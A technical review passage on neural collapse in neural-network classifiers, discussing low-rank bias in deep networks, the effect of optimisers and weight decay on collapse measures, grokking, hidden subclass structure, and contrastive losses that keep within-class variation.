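In deep networks without residual connections, weight decay can favour class means that do not form a simplex and are not even perpendicular. *Neural Collapse versus Low-rank Bias* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2024) studies free embeddings that pass through L weight matrices with ReLUs between them, under squared-error loss and weight decay on every matrix.

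The preference comes from the cost of a product of matrices. For two factors, half the sum of their squared norms is at least the nuclear norm of the product, as in the convex form of cross-entropy. For L factors and a product with singular values s_i, the minimum is

(L/2) Σ s_i^(2/L)

As L grows, each non-zero s_i^(2/L) approaches 1, so the sum approaches the number of non-zero singular values, which is the rank. Ten singular values of 1 and five of 2 both give a sum of 10 when L = 2. When L = 4, the sums are 10 and 7.1, so the product with lower rank has the smaller sum.

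In this model, full neural collapse on a ten-class problem would give the class means rank 10 at every layer. Súkeník and colleagues construct a solution with lower loss by matching the classes to the ten possible pairs from five coordinates. The class for coordinates 1 and 2 has its mean at (1, 1, 0, 0, 0), and so on, so the class means need only rank 5 in the intermediate layers.

The last hidden layer then separates the classes again. It has one unit for each pair, which adds the three coordinates outside the pair and subtracts the two inside it. The result is −2 for the pair's own class, 0 for classes that share one coordinate with it and 2 for classes that share none. After the ReLU changes −2 to 0, the ten class means are linearly independent, so the linear layer can still give each class its own label.

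These solutions have a lower loss than full neural collapse when there are at least four layers and at least six classes, or three layers and at least ten classes. With two layers or two classes, full neural collapse remains optimal.

Within-class collapse still occurs in these solutions. Súkeník and colleagues prove that at every global minimum, for any number of layers, all samples of a class have the same last-layer embedding. Only the angles between class means change. In the ten-class example, the cosine between two class means is 1/3 if the classes share a coordinate and 0 otherwise.

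The proof assumes that two samples of a class have different embeddings in an optimal solution. Either sample could then represent the whole class, which gives two optimal solutions with the same weights. The gradient for the last weight matrix must be zero in both, and the two gradients differ only in the contribution of this one embedding. Súkeník and colleagues show that both gradients can be zero only if the two embeddings are equal. For earlier layers, they prove approximate collapse with a slightly smoothed ReLU.

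They also trained a ResNet-20 followed by five fully connected layers, with strong weight decay on all weights. In the third of these layers, the class means had rank 8 or 9 on CIFAR-10 and between 5 and 7 on MNIST, where one network reached the arrangement based on pairs. On both datasets, the classes collapsed at every fully connected layer. In the free-embedding model, weak weight decay and wide layers often led to the full-rank solution instead, although its loss was higher.

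Garrod and Keating (2024), in *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias*, extend the result to cross-entropy. They argue that training still reaches full neural collapse so often because these solutions are more common in the loss landscape than the alternatives.

Residual connections remove the conflict in the free-embedding model. A residual layer with zero weights passes its input on unchanged, so adding such layers doesn't increase the loss, and Súkeník and colleagues point out that the single-layer solution stays optimal at any depth.

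## Weight decay, optimiser and training time

Even if a loss favours collapse, training may end before collapse occurs. The gradient of cross-entropy shrinks as predictions improve. Weight decay can remove differences that don't affect the loss, but it acts slowly. With learning rate η and decay strength λ, it takes about 1/(ηλ) steps to shrink a weight by a factor of e (about 2.7).

Typical schedules leave less time for this than the number of epochs suggests. Zhao and colleagues trained networks for 200 epochs in batches of 128, and cut the learning rate to a tenth after one third of the run and again after two thirds. With 60,000 images, this is about 94,000 steps, but the last two thirds contribute only a tenth of the summed learning rate. Under plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which follows the gradient of each batch, with an initial learning rate of 0.01 and weight decay of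 0.0005, a component of the weights that has no effect on the loss would shrink by only 16% over the whole run. With weight decay of 0.05, it would shrink by a factor of more than 30 million.

### Six optimisers compared

Zhao and colleagues ran 3,888 such trainings to test how the optimiser affects collapse. They trained two small image networks, ResNet9 and VGG9, on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The optimisers were SGD, Adam and Signum, which moves every weight by the same amount in the direction given by the sign of an averaged gradient. They used each with coupled weight decay and with decoupled decay (SGDW, AdamW and SignumW). For every combination they tried three learning rates, six momentum values and six decay strengths. They analysed the roughly 2,500 runs that reached 99% training accuracy.

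The table gives final values for ResNet9 on Fashion-MNIST, with training modelled on the 2020 experiments. NC1 is the pseudoinverse measure of within-class spread. NC2 measures how far the class means are from a simplex. NC3 measures how far the weight vectors are from the centred class means, after scaling both sets to the same overall size. All three are zero under full neural collapse.

| Optimiser | Weight decay | NC1 | Fall in NC1 since initialisation | NC2 | NC3 |
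|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | Coupled | 0.05 | 99.3% | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| SGDW | Decoupled | 0.26 | 96.3% | 0.46 | 0.80 |
| Adam | Coupled | 0.04 | 99.5% | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| AdamW | Decoupled | 0.20 | 97.2% | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Signum | Coupled | 0.13 | 98.1% | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| SignumW | Decoupled | 0.30 | 95.7% | 1.15 | 1.40 |

Within-class spread (NC1) fell by more than 95% with every optimiser, though five times as much remained with AdamW as with Adam. AdamW failed more clearly on NC3, which fell by 45%, compared with 80% for Adam. Zhao and colleagues conclude that neural collapse does not emerge under AdamW, which is true of the full pattern but not of intra-class collapse. The AdamW run with the lowest NC3 used a weight decay of 5, a hundred times that of the corresponding Adam run. Its NC1 was 0.01, lower than Adam's 0.04, but its NC3 was still 0.49, compared with Adam's 0.17.

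Rupa also found that representations of the same class clustered tightly with AdamW. In a small vision transformer trained on MNIST, first with cross-entropy and then with squared error, the trace ratio levelled off between 0.015 and 0.021.

Part of the gap between coupled and decoupled decay is a difference in strength. Momentum accumulates past gradients, so at a momentum of 0.9 a steady gradient moves the weights ten times as far per step as it would without momentum. In SGD, coupled decay is part of the gradient, so momentum also multiplies it by ten, but it does not multiply decoupled decay. At the same nominal strength, SGDW therefore has a tenth as much decay relative to the gradient, which probably explains much of its high NC1 in the table. SGDW's best run reached an NC1 of 0.01.

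Zhao and colleagues trained two networks using SGD, one with momentum of 0.7 and the other with 0.9, and otherwise identical settings. Both ended with almost the same training loss, but the measures of collapse were considerably lower at 0.9. The same arithmetic may explain this difference, since coupled decay acts three times as fast at 0.9 as at 0.7.

The strength of weight decay alone does not explain the gap between Adam and AdamW, because AdamW's NC3 stayed high even with decay several orders of magnitude stronger. On MNIST, Zhao and colleagues kept the total decay at 0.0005 and gradually shifted it from the decoupled to the coupled form. NC2 and NC3 improved smoothly, while validation accuracy hardly changed. A ResNet-50 on ImageNet showed the same contrast between Adam and AdamW. Preliminary runs with vision transformers were less clear, because NC3 under both optimisers first fell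 and then rose as decay increased.

Removing weight decay had a larger effect on NC1. SGD without decay reached perfect training accuracy within 40 epochs, but NC1 was still about 0.2 after 2,000 epochs. The best SGD run with decay reached about 0.02 in 200 epochs. An NC1 of 0.2 is only about 3% of the value at initialisation, so most of the contraction happened even without decay. Zhao and colleagues accept that these runs cannot rule out full collapse in the limit, which the analysis of unpenalised training predicts for free embeddings.

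### The sum of the weight vectors

To explain the optimisers' behaviour, Zhao and colleagues introduced a further quantity, NC0, based on the sum of the classifier's weight vectors:

s = w_1 + w_2 + … + w_C

In full neural collapse the weight vectors form a simplex, so they sum to zero. The advantage of s is that its path during training is easy to calculate. For one sample with embedding h and label y, the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to w_c is (q_c − 1)h if c = y and q_c h otherwise, where q_c is the predicted probability of class c. Adding these gradients over all classes gives

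(q_1 + … + q_C − 1)h = 0

because the probabilities sum to 1. The loss therefore never changes s. Under SGD without momentum, only weight decay does:

s_new = (1 − ηλ)s

After t steps at a constant learning rate, s equals its initial value times (1 − ηλ)^t. With η = 0.01 and λ = 0.05, s halves every 1,386 steps, or about three epochs of Fashion-MNIST. Zhao and colleagues prove that the decline is also exponential with momentum, for both kinds of decay. If λ is zero, s stays at its initial value.

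All of this happens whether or not the classes tighten. If we froze the encoder at its random initial weights and trained only the linear layer, s would shrink at exactly the same rate while the within-class spread stayed constant. A small s is therefore no evidence of intra-class collapse. A large s does not rule out collapse either, because adding the same vector to every w_c changes s but shifts all of a sample's scores by the same amount, which leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged.

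Such a shared vector may also account for much of AdamW's poor NC3. The centred class means sum to zero, so any component all the weight vectors share counts as a mismatch. If the weight vectors matched the class means perfectly apart from a shared component with 23% of their total squared length, NC3 would be 0.49, the value in AdamW's best run. Across 399 ResNet9 runs on Fashion-MNIST, NC0 accounted for 73% of the variation in NC3 but was much less closely related to NC1.

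Zhao and colleagues describe convergence of NC0 to zero as a necessary condition for neural collapse, but their proof establishes this only for s divided by the overall size of the weights. Without weight decay, the weights can grow without limit, so this ratio can approach zero even if s stays constant. The distinction matters little for the runs with weight decay, because the divided and undivided versions followed the same trends.

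### Why the form of decay matters for sign-based steps

The theorems about adaptive optimisers concern SignGD, a simplified form of Adam that uses only the sign of each component of the current gradient. Zhao and colleagues fix the embeddings in a fully collapsed simplex arrangement, with one dimension per class, and train only the linear layer, starting from zero.

In each column of the weight matrix, the gradient then has one negative entry and C − 1 positive ones, which sum to zero. Taking signs destroys this balance. The entries become a single −1 and C − 1 copies of +1, which sum to C − 2, so every step pushes s in the same direction. Decoupled decay eventually stops the growth, when every weight has reached 1/λ or −1/λ. At that point

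‖s‖²/C = (C − 2)²/λ²

which is 64/λ² for ten classes.

With coupled decay, the optimiser takes the sign of the sum of the gradient and the decay term. A weight stops moving in one direction when the two terms cancel. Over the classes, the gradients sum to zero and the decay terms sum to λs, so the terms can cancel for every weight only if λs is zero. Zhao and colleagues prove that s goes to zero if the learning rate decreases on a suitable schedule. In their theorems, proofs and text, the coupled form is the one that converges, but their summary table swaps the two results and lists SignGD with decoupled decay as convergent instead.

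Both theorems fix the embeddings at their class means, so the within-class spread is zero throughout. In the decoupled case, the final weight vectors form an exact simplex once their shared component is removed. The theorem explains how AdamW can build up a large common component in the linear layer, but not whether AdamW reduces within-class spread.

### How the spread shrinks under squared error

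The clearest account of the contraction over time comes from squared-error loss, which penalises the squared differences between the scores and a target of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. For any given embeddings, the best linear layer is then an ordinary least-squares regression with an explicit formula. Han, Papyan and Donoho (2022), in *Neural Collapse Under MSE Loss*, use it to split the loss into three parts:

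- the scatter of the scores within each class;
- the error in the scores of the class means;
- the extra loss incurred because the actual linear layer differs from the best one.

They measured these parts in three kinds of network on five datasets. The third part soon became negligible, which means the linear layer stayed close to its best value as the embeddings changed. The second part fell fastest, leaving the scatter within classes as the dominant part. The class means therefore settled into their arrangement early, and the later epochs mainly reduced the scatter within classes.

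In their theory, Han, Papyan and Donoho treat the embeddings as free variables, omit weight decay and keep the linear layer at its optimal value throughout, a condition they call the central path. They also continually rescale the embeddings to keep the within-class covariance equal to the identity matrix. Collapse then appears as class means moving apart while the spread around them stays fixed. The rescaling does not change the predictions, because least-squares regression compensates for any invertible linear map of its inputs.

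Let ω_1, …, ω_{C−1} be the non-zero singular values of the matrix of centred class means in these coordinates. They measure how far apart the means are in each principal direction, in units of the within-class standard deviation. A short calculation gives the loss as

½ Σ_j 1/(C + ω_j²)

The loss is lower when each ω_j is larger, but its slope is ω_j/(C + ω_j²)², which weakens roughly as 1/ω_j³. If ω_j grows at a rate proportional to this slope, integrating gives the form that Han, Papyan and Donoho derive:

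c₁ log ω_j + c₂ ω_j² + c₃ ω_j⁴ = a_j + t

The positive constants c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the same for every direction, while a_j depends on the starting point. Eventually the fourth power dominates, so every ω_j grows as the fourth root of t. The differences between the a_j become negligible, so the ratios between the ω_j approach 1 and the class means approach a simplex.

In the rescaled coordinates, the pseudoinverse measure is the sum of 1/ω_j² over j, so it falls as 1/√t. Reducing it tenfold requires training for a hundred times as long. This decay is slow, but far faster than in the earlier example of cross-entropy without a penalty.

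Actual training does not rescale the embeddings in this way. Tirer and colleagues drop the rescaling and the other special assumptions, but still treat the embeddings as free variables and use the best linear layer for them. They prove that the trace ratio then falls steadily under gradient descent with very small steps, and falls exponentially if the loss includes squared-norm penalties. In this model, regularisation affects the speed of collapse as well as its end point.

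In real networks, too, representations tended to converge to their class means faster with squared error than with cross-entropy. Han, Papyan and Donoho compared their networks with those from the 2020 experiments, which were trained with the same procedure. ResNet and DenseNet on STL-10 were exceptions to several of the trends and sometimes collapsed more slowly than the other networks.

### The time of onset

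To study when collapse happens, Rupa recorded the first epoch at which the trace ratio fell below a threshold in networks that switched to squared error after 200 epochs. The stall under cross-entropy alone, described earlier, occurred in a single run, which is evidence that such a stall can happen but not of how common it is.

Among the runs that collapsed, those with the same network and dataset had a similar average embedding length at onset. In twelve runs of the five-layer ReLU network on MNIST, with different widths, depths and decay strengths, this length averaged 1.05 with a standard deviation of 0.07. For ResNet-20, it was 5.87 on MNIST, 1.68 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.52 on CIFAR-10.

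Rupa offers a rough calculation for the value near 1, assuming that embeddings and weight vectors have equal length and form a simplex of ten classes. Under squared error with target scores of 1 and 0, the best length is then about √0.9, or 0.95, and weak decay hardly changes it. The equal-length assumption matters because the targets fix only the product of the two lengths, so doubling the embeddings' length and halving the weight vectors' would give the same scores. The much larger value for ResNet-20 on MNIST suggests that this assumption does not hold in general.

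Rupa tested whether short embeddings trigger collapse by multiplying the weights of the last hidden layer by 0.3 or 3 just before the switch to squared error, with three runs per condition.

| Factor | Embedding length after rescaling | Epoch of collapse | Length at collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.9 | 317 ± 6 | 1.09 |
| 1 | 16.2 | 287 ± 35 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 48.7 | 317 ± 46 | 1.05 |

The length returned to nearly the same value from all three starting points, and starting closer to that value did not make collapse happen earlier. Rupa concludes that the length is a marker of the collapsed state, not its cause. With so few runs, a modest effect on timing could have been missed. The length also gave no useful early warning, because it crossed its final value only shortly before collapse and no earlier than the training loss or the other signals Rupa compared.

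Weight decay affected the timing more clearly. With Adam and coupled decay, the five-layer network collapsed at about epoch 380 for λ = 0.00001, 290 for 0.00005 and 297 for 0.0001. The network took about twice as long to collapse with the weakest decay as with the other two, counting from the switch to squared error. At 0.0005, the trace ratio stalled near 0.03 in all three runs.

Rupa describes this as a middle range of decay that works, but its upper limit depends on the threshold used. A ratio of 0.03 fails the 0.01 threshold used for these networks but would pass the 0.05 threshold used for shallower ones. The study is also small, with three seeds in most conditions and no dataset with more than ten classes. Attempts to extend it to CIFAR-100 failed because switching to squared error destabilised the networks.

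### Delayed generalisation

In some experiments, networks show grokking: they fit their training data early but perform poorly on new data until much later, when their accuracy on it rises suddenly. Collapse can also come long after a network fits its training data, so several groups have asked whether the two are connected.

Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence*, argue that late contraction of the classes causes the late improvement. Their argument begins with the spread of new samples around the true mean of their class. If that mean lies a distance m on the correct side of the boundary with another class, and the variance of the class is v, then at most a fraction

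v/(v + m²)

of new samples can fall on the wrong side. With m = 0.5, reducing v from 0.25 to 0.01 lowers this limit from 50% to about 4%. Sakamoto and Sato also bound the difference between the variance in the training set and the variance in new data. The bound shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of training samples per class, if the network's complexity stays fixed.

The timing result builds on the proof by Jacot and colleagues, which has a fast phase and a slow phase. Apart from logarithmic factors, the training loss becomes small after about 1/η steps and the within-class spread after about 1/(ηλ), where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. The second time can be far longer when weight decay is weak. Both times are upper bounds, so collapse could happen sooner.

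Sakamoto and Sato tested the idea with a four-layer network on MNIST, whose initial weights were eight times their usual size. The within-class spread of the training embeddings, relative to the greatest embedding length, fell at about the time test accuracy rose, not when the network first fitted the training set. Stronger weight decay made both changes happen earlier. In their main example, the learning rate η was 0.001 and the weight decay λ was 0.01, so 1/(ηλ) was 100,000 steps. At that point the training embeddings had nearly collapsed and test accuracy was 88%. They used AdamW, which the theorem does not cover, but the result is further evidence that decoupled weight decay does not prevent within-class spread from shrinking.

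Weight decay could, however, bring about both collapse and generalisation without one causing the other. In *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025) give reasons to doubt that collapse causes generalisation. They trained a two-layer transformer on modular arithmetic, such as adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number. The ratio of within-class spread to the distance between class means fell sharply when the network began to generalise, but it had already been falling while the network was only memorising. Measured flatness, or how little the loss changes when the last layer's weights change slightly, stayed poor until generalisation began.

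They also added a term to the loss that kept a CIFAR-10 network's representations of each class from clustering tightly. The network generalised as well as one trained normally. When they instead pushed networks away from flat solutions, generalisation came late, even on tasks where grokking does not usually occur.

These results count against collapse as a general explanation of grokking. They are consistent with Sakamoto and Sato's bound, under which tight classes in new data are sufficient but not necessary for low error. Contraction may still drive the late improvement in particular cases, such as the MNIST network with large initial weights. Preventing contraction in that network while leaving weight decay unchanged would test this more directly than varying the decay.

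## Variation that remains within a class, and losses that preserve it

A network can have a very low trace ratio and still keep the subclasses of a class apart. Suppose a class consists of two equally common subclasses whose means lie 0.06 apart, and the embeddings scatter around those means with a standard deviation of 0.01 along the line between them. If the class means lie at distance 1 from the global mean and there is no other spread, the trace ratio is 0.03² + 0.01² = 0.001, a tenth of Rupa's stricter threshold. Yet a boundary halfway between the subclass means is three standard deviations from each, so if the scatter is normally distributed, only about 0.1% of the embeddings fall on the wrong side.

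### Subclasses inside nearly collapsed embeddings

In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) looked for such hidden structure in trained networks. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs, such as airplane with dog and cat with ship, and trained a ResNet-18 on the five merged labels. The network collapsed by the usual measures. The pseudoinverse measure fell as in earlier experiments, and the five class means approached a simplex.

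They then tried to recover the original ten classes from the embeddings. Within each merged class, they reduced the embeddings to two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that preserves which points are neighbours, and split them into two groups with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. They used the group numbers as labels to train a linear classifier on the original embeddings. This classifier reached over 93% accuracy on the ten-class test set, close to that of a ResNet-18 trained with all ten labels. They used the original labels only to decide which group to call "cat" and which "ship", but they had to know that each merged class had two parts.

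t-SNE adapts to the local scale of the data, so it can reveal clusters that are tiny compared with the distances between classes. The clusters were also visible without it. At the end of training, two images from the same original class were closer on average than two images that shared only a merged label. The difference persisted after 1,000 epochs.

Early in training, the embeddings formed ten clusters that matched the original classes, and the merged labels drew these together only later. In a reverse experiment, Yang and colleagues randomly split each original class into two labels, and the embeddings again first formed ten clusters instead of 20. At the end of training, the two halves of an original class were still closer to each other than to other classes.

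How much structure survives depends on how different the subclasses look. CIFAR-100 has 20 official superclasses of five similar classes each. In a network trained on these superclasses, bicycles and motorcycles overlapped but were separate from buses, trains and pickup trucks. Crabs and lobsters also overlapped. The classes within random groups of five separated much better.

Yang and colleagues also prove that a network with one hidden layer can keep two Gaussian clouds apart when both have the same label. Their proof uses a loss that approximates the usual one only while the network's outputs are small, so it helps to explain how the separation arises but not why it persists through the terminal phase. The separation appeared in ResNet and DenseNet but not in VGG, and its strength varied with the learning rate and weight decay.

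### A measure that rises as the spread falls

Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto found that a different kind of within-class variability, which concerns correlations between the units of a layer, increases during collapse. For each class, they computed the correlation between the activations of every pair of units across the images of that class and took its absolute value. They call the resulting network of connections a class connectome, by analogy with brain imaging.

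The method for comparing two connectomes comes from topology. If we delete all connections weaker than some threshold and gradually raise the threshold, the network breaks into more and more pieces. A network of 4,096 units breaks 4,095 times, and the thresholds at which it breaks form a sorted list. The distance between two connectomes is the average squared difference between their lists.

Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto randomly split the images of each class in half and measured the distance between the connectomes of the two halves. At the last hidden layer, this distance grew during training by a factor of 81 on MNIST, 242 on Fashion-MNIST, 61 on CIFAR-10 and 14 on CIFAR-100. The ratio of this distance to the distance between different classes rose from 0.01 to 0.72 on MNIST, from 0.01 to 0.26 on Fashion-MNIST, from 0.03 to 0.63 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.11 to 0.28 on CIFAR-100. Over the same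 period, the pseudoinverse measure fell by two to four orders of magnitude.

These results are compatible because a correlation does not depend on the size of the variation. Shrinking every embedding's deviation from its class mean by a factor of 1,000 divides the within-class variance by a million but leaves the correlations unchanged. NC1 therefore implies nothing about correlations, although Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto describe the rise as the opposite of what one would expect from NC1.

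The halves of a class can differ more as the class tightens. For example, suppose two units have zero activation for all 5,000 images of a class except one, for which both have an activation of 0.1. They add only about 0.000004 to the variance of the class. Their correlation is exactly 1 in the half that contains this image. In the other half both units are constant, so their correlation is undefined, and Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto set it to zero in such cases.

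At the end of training, 24% to 56% of the units in the last hidden layer of their networks were silent for all images of a typical class, and most of these were active for some other class. Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto repeated the analysis using only units that were silent for fewer than a fifth of the classes. The distance between halves still grew by factors of 63, 217 and 47 on the three ten-class datasets. On CIFAR-100, only 161 units remained, and the ratio barely changed. This correction does not remove units that respond to just a few images, so the explanation above remains possible.

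A high ratio also does not mean the embeddings carry more information about the images. At a ratio of 0.72, two random halves of one class differ almost as much as two different classes, so the connectome describes its class less reliably. This variation may be mostly noise, unlike the variation Yang and colleagues found, which corresponds to recognisable subclasses. Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto used one random split per training run and tested only the ReLU activation function.

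### What full collapse costs

If all photographs of dogs have the same embedding, no classifier that uses the embeddings can tell a spaniel from a terrier. This does not matter when both have the label "dog", but it does if someone later reuses the network to recognise breeds. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2022) study this kind of reuse, called coarse-to-fine transfer, in *Perfectly Balanced*. They train a network on broad classes, freeze it, and fit a linear classifier to its embeddings using finer labels.

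They prove that if the training embeddings have collapsed under a supervised contrastive loss, the error on finer classes approaches its maximum as the amount of data grows. Under their error measure, a prediction is correct only if the correct subclass receives at least γ times the probability of the wrong one, where γ is greater than 1. After collapse both subclasses receive a probability of one half, so every prediction counts as an error, even though guessing would be right half the time.

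Trained networks keep more variation within a class than the theorem suggests. Chen and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with only two labels, animal and vehicle. If the embeddings revealed only these labels, the best strategy would be to guess one fixed class for every animal and another for every vehicle, which gives 20% accuracy on the ten original classes. The network trained with the supervised contrastive loss reached 51.8%. A network trained with a self-supervised loss instead reached 77.6%, so the supervised contrastive loss still removed a good deal of detail. Both networks also had a cross-entropy term for the two broad labels.

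### Why training may discard subclasses

Collapse on the training set does not imply collapse on new images. Xue, Joshi and colleagues prove this for a linear network and a simplified supervised contrastive loss in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (2023). In their data, one direction of the input identifies the class (for example, dog or cat) and another identifies the subclass (fluffy or not). Other directions carry noise and irrelevant features, such as the background. The inputs have far more dimensions than the training set has samples.

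Every minimiser of the loss gives all training samples of a class the same embedding. Some minimisers still respond strongly to the subclass direction, so a linear classifier can predict the subclass of new samples almost perfectly. This is possible because the network can use the noise in each training sample to cancel the effect of that sample's subclass.

Take two training images from one class. Let the first coordinate be +1 or −1 according to the subclass, and let the other two contain noise peculiar to one image each:

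(1, 0.1, 0) and (−1, 0, 0.1)

A linear unit with weights (1, −10, 10) outputs 0 for both training images, so the subclasses merge on the training set. In a new image the noise lies in other coordinates, so the unit outputs 1 or −1, depending on the subclass. Weights of (0, 0, 0) merge the subclasses on both the training images and new ones. Their squared length is 0, compared with 201 for the first set.

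Xue and colleagues prove that the minimiser with the smallest weights puts no weight on the subclass direction when the subclass feature averages to zero over the data, and almost none otherwise. They conjecture that gradient descent causes collapse on new data because of simplicity bias, its tendency to find simple solutions such as this one. They do not prove that gradient descent reaches this minimiser, and theorists disagree about which solutions it tends to reach for losses of this kind. Weight decay would also push training towards the minimiser with the smallest weights.

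The course of training fits the conjecture. Xue and colleagues prove that gradient descent learns the subclass early if the subclass feature has a large enough average over the data. In simulations it later unlearns the subclass. They saw a similar pattern in a ResNet-18 trained with the supervised contrastive loss on the 20 superclasses of CIFAR-100. Test accuracy on the 100 finer classes rose for about 200 epochs and then fell, while accuracy on the superclasses kept rising.

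That network's final accuracy on the finer classes was 26.1%, not far above the 20% possible under complete collapse. Chen and colleagues reached 56.1% with the same superclasses and a similar loss, but they also used a cross-entropy term, dropout and label smoothing. The amount of detail that survives therefore depends heavily on the training procedure, even with the same labels.

### Mixing supervised and self-supervised losses

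One way to keep variation within a class is to add a loss that treats every image as distinct. Lee and colleagues analyse the mixture

(1 − α) · supervised part + α · self-supervised part

where α lies between 0 and 1. For an anchor z, both parts have the form

−log( exp(z·z⁺/τ) / Σ_w exp(z·w/τ) )

with temperature τ and a sum over all embeddings. The positive z⁺ is a different sample of the anchor's class in the supervised part, and an augmented copy of the anchor in the self-supervised part.

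For C classes of n samples each, embeddings of length 1 and at least Cn − 1 dimensions, Lee and colleagues prove that every minimiser belongs to a family with a single parameter δ. All copies of one sample coincide. The cosine between two different samples of the same class is

1 − δ² Cn/(Cn − 1)

and the cosine between samples of different classes is

−1/(C − 1) + δ² C(n − 1)/((C − 1)(Cn − 1))

At δ = 0, each class is a single point, and these points form a simplex. At δ = 1, the two cosines are equal, and every sample has its own corner of a larger simplex. The minimiser always has δ between these values, so samples of the same class are never further apart than samples of different classes.

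With two classes of two samples each, the cosine is 1 − 4δ²/3 between samples of the same class and −1 + 2δ²/3 between samples of different classes. We can place the samples of the first class at (a, b, 0) and (a, −b, 0), and those of the second at (−a, 0, b) and (−a, 0, −b), where b² = 2δ²/3 and a² = 1 − b². The within-class variance is then b² and the between-class variance is a².

| δ | Same-class cosine | Cross-class cosine | Within-class variance | Arrangement |
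|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | Two opposite points |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | −0.83 | 0.17 | Two short pairs at right angles |
| 1 | −0.33 | −0.33 | 0.67 | Regular tetrahedron |
| 1.22 | −1 | 0 | 1 | Each class split between opposite points |

The two variances add up to 1 at every δ and for any number of classes and samples, so more spread within classes means less separation between their means. The last row lies outside the range that can minimise the mixture.

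### When the variance stays positive

Lee and colleagues find exactly when the best δ is greater than zero. Writing E for exp(C/((C − 1)τ)), the condition is

α > (Cn − 1 + E)/(Cn − n + nE)

For two classes of two samples each at a temperature of 1, the threshold is 0.62. With α = 0.5, both classes collapse. With α = 0.8, the same-class cosine is 0.43, the cross-class cosine is −0.71, and the within-class variance is 0.29.

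The threshold is always above 1/n and approaches it as the temperature falls. At α = 1/n, the anchor's own copy has the same weight as each of the other n − 1 members of its class, as if the positive were an independent draw from the class. Collapse is then optimal, by the diagonal argument for same-class positives. To prevent collapse, the loss has to give the anchor's own copy more weight than each other member, though at low temperatures slightly more is enough.

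For ten large classes, α must exceed 0.804 at a temperature of 0.9 and 0.549 at 0.5. At 0.1, a common choice in practice, almost any positive α is enough. The same condition can be written as a limit on the temperature, which for large classes is

τ < 1/( (1 − 1/C) log(1 + C(1 − α)/α) )

Lee and colleagues summarise this as requiring τ to be at most about 1/log C. That rule is right for α = 0.5 but not in general. For ten classes, 1/log C is 0.43, while the formula allows τ up to about 1.5 when α = 0.9.

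A positive variance can still be very small, and its size depends on the batch. Training compares only samples in the same batch, so n in the formulas is the number of samples per class in a batch. For ten classes, α = 0.5 and τ = 0.1, the predicted within-class variance is 0.20 with ten samples per class and 0.52 with 200. Lee and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 10, 50 and 200 samples per class in each batch. The measured variances agreed well with the theory, even though the embeddings had only 128 dimensions, far fewer than the theorem requires for the larger batches.

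### Transfer to other datasets

Lee and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes at a temperature of 0.1. They then fitted linear classifiers for 11 other datasets, including bird species, dog breeds, textures and food.

| α | Within-class variance | Average accuracy on 11 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.014 | 68.00% |
| 0.2 | 0.021 | 68.16% |
| 0.4 | 0.078 | 68.42% |
| 0.5 | 0.133 | 69.06% |
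| 0.6 | 0.192 | 68.72% |
| 0.8 | 0.325 | 68.36% |
| 1 | 0.830 | 63.06% |

An intermediate variance gave the best average, but it was only one percentage point higher than with the purely supervised loss. Removing the supervised part lowered the average by far more than that. The gains were smaller still in tests with one or five labelled examples per class, and in object detection the best mixture improved the score only from 53.21 to 53.27. When Lee and colleagues transferred networks from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, variances between about 0.4 and 0.8 gave the best results, so the best variance differs between datasets.

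The effect may be small because Lee and colleagues measured the variance at the output of a projection head, which they removed before the transfer tests. The encoder underneath may have kept more variation.

The benefit was larger when the new task was separating the subclasses of the training classes. In the CIFAR-100 experiment by Xue and colleagues, a mixed loss with a weight of 0.2 on the self-supervised part raised subclass accuracy from 26.1% to 41.4%. They also prove, for their linear network, that the smallest minimiser of such a mixed loss can retain both the class and the subclass when minimising either loss alone would discard one of them.

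### A class-conditional loss

Chen and colleagues replace the self-supervised part with a class-conditional term, which compares only samples of the same class. Its positive is an augmented copy of the anchor, and its negatives are other members of the anchor's class. In their supervised part, the negatives come only from other classes. The supervised part therefore pulls class members together and pushes classes apart, while the class-conditional term spreads out each class.

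This division requires a larger α than the mixture of Lee and colleagues. For two large classes at opposite points, suppose each class acquires a small within-class variance V. The supervised part rises by V/τ because positives are less similar, and by another V/τ because the class means are shorter and therefore closer together. The class-conditional part falls by V/τ. The total change is

2(1 − α)V/τ − αV/τ

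which is negative only if α is greater than 2/3. In the mixture of Lee and colleagues, both parts push members of a class apart, because both sums include all the data.

Chen and colleagues reach the same threshold by comparing three arrangements of two classes: full collapse, both classes spread evenly over the whole sphere, and each class split between two nearby points. The split arrangement has the lowest loss of the three when α is between 2/3 and an upper limit that depends on the temperature and the number of dimensions. In high dimensions, this limit is very close to 2/3. With 128 dimensions and a temperature of 0.1, it is about 0.68, and the two points of a class are then at most about 7° apart. The theorem does not identify the best arrangement overall. In experiments on CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues saw collapse at low α, clusters within classes over a small range of α, and nearly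 uniform spread at high α.

Lee and colleagues object that the class-conditional term can put samples of the same class further apart than samples of different classes. This happens in the last row of the table above, a minimiser of the term for two classes of two samples, where members of a class are opposite each other. But their proof covers only the class-conditional term, not its combination with the supervised part. In their comparison on the 11 transfer datasets, the class-conditional loss averaged 68.84% and their mixture 69.06%, and each did better on about half of the datasets.

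### Spread that corresponds to subclasses

Neither loss directly determines which images end up close together within a class. If an encoder can produce any arrangement, it can swap the embeddings of two dogs, along with those of their augmented copies, without changing the loss. A class could therefore have plenty of variance while spaniels and terriers are thoroughly mixed. Chen and colleagues prove this for their loss, and show that the error in coarse-to-fine transfer depends on how tightly each subclass clusters relative to the spread of the whole class.

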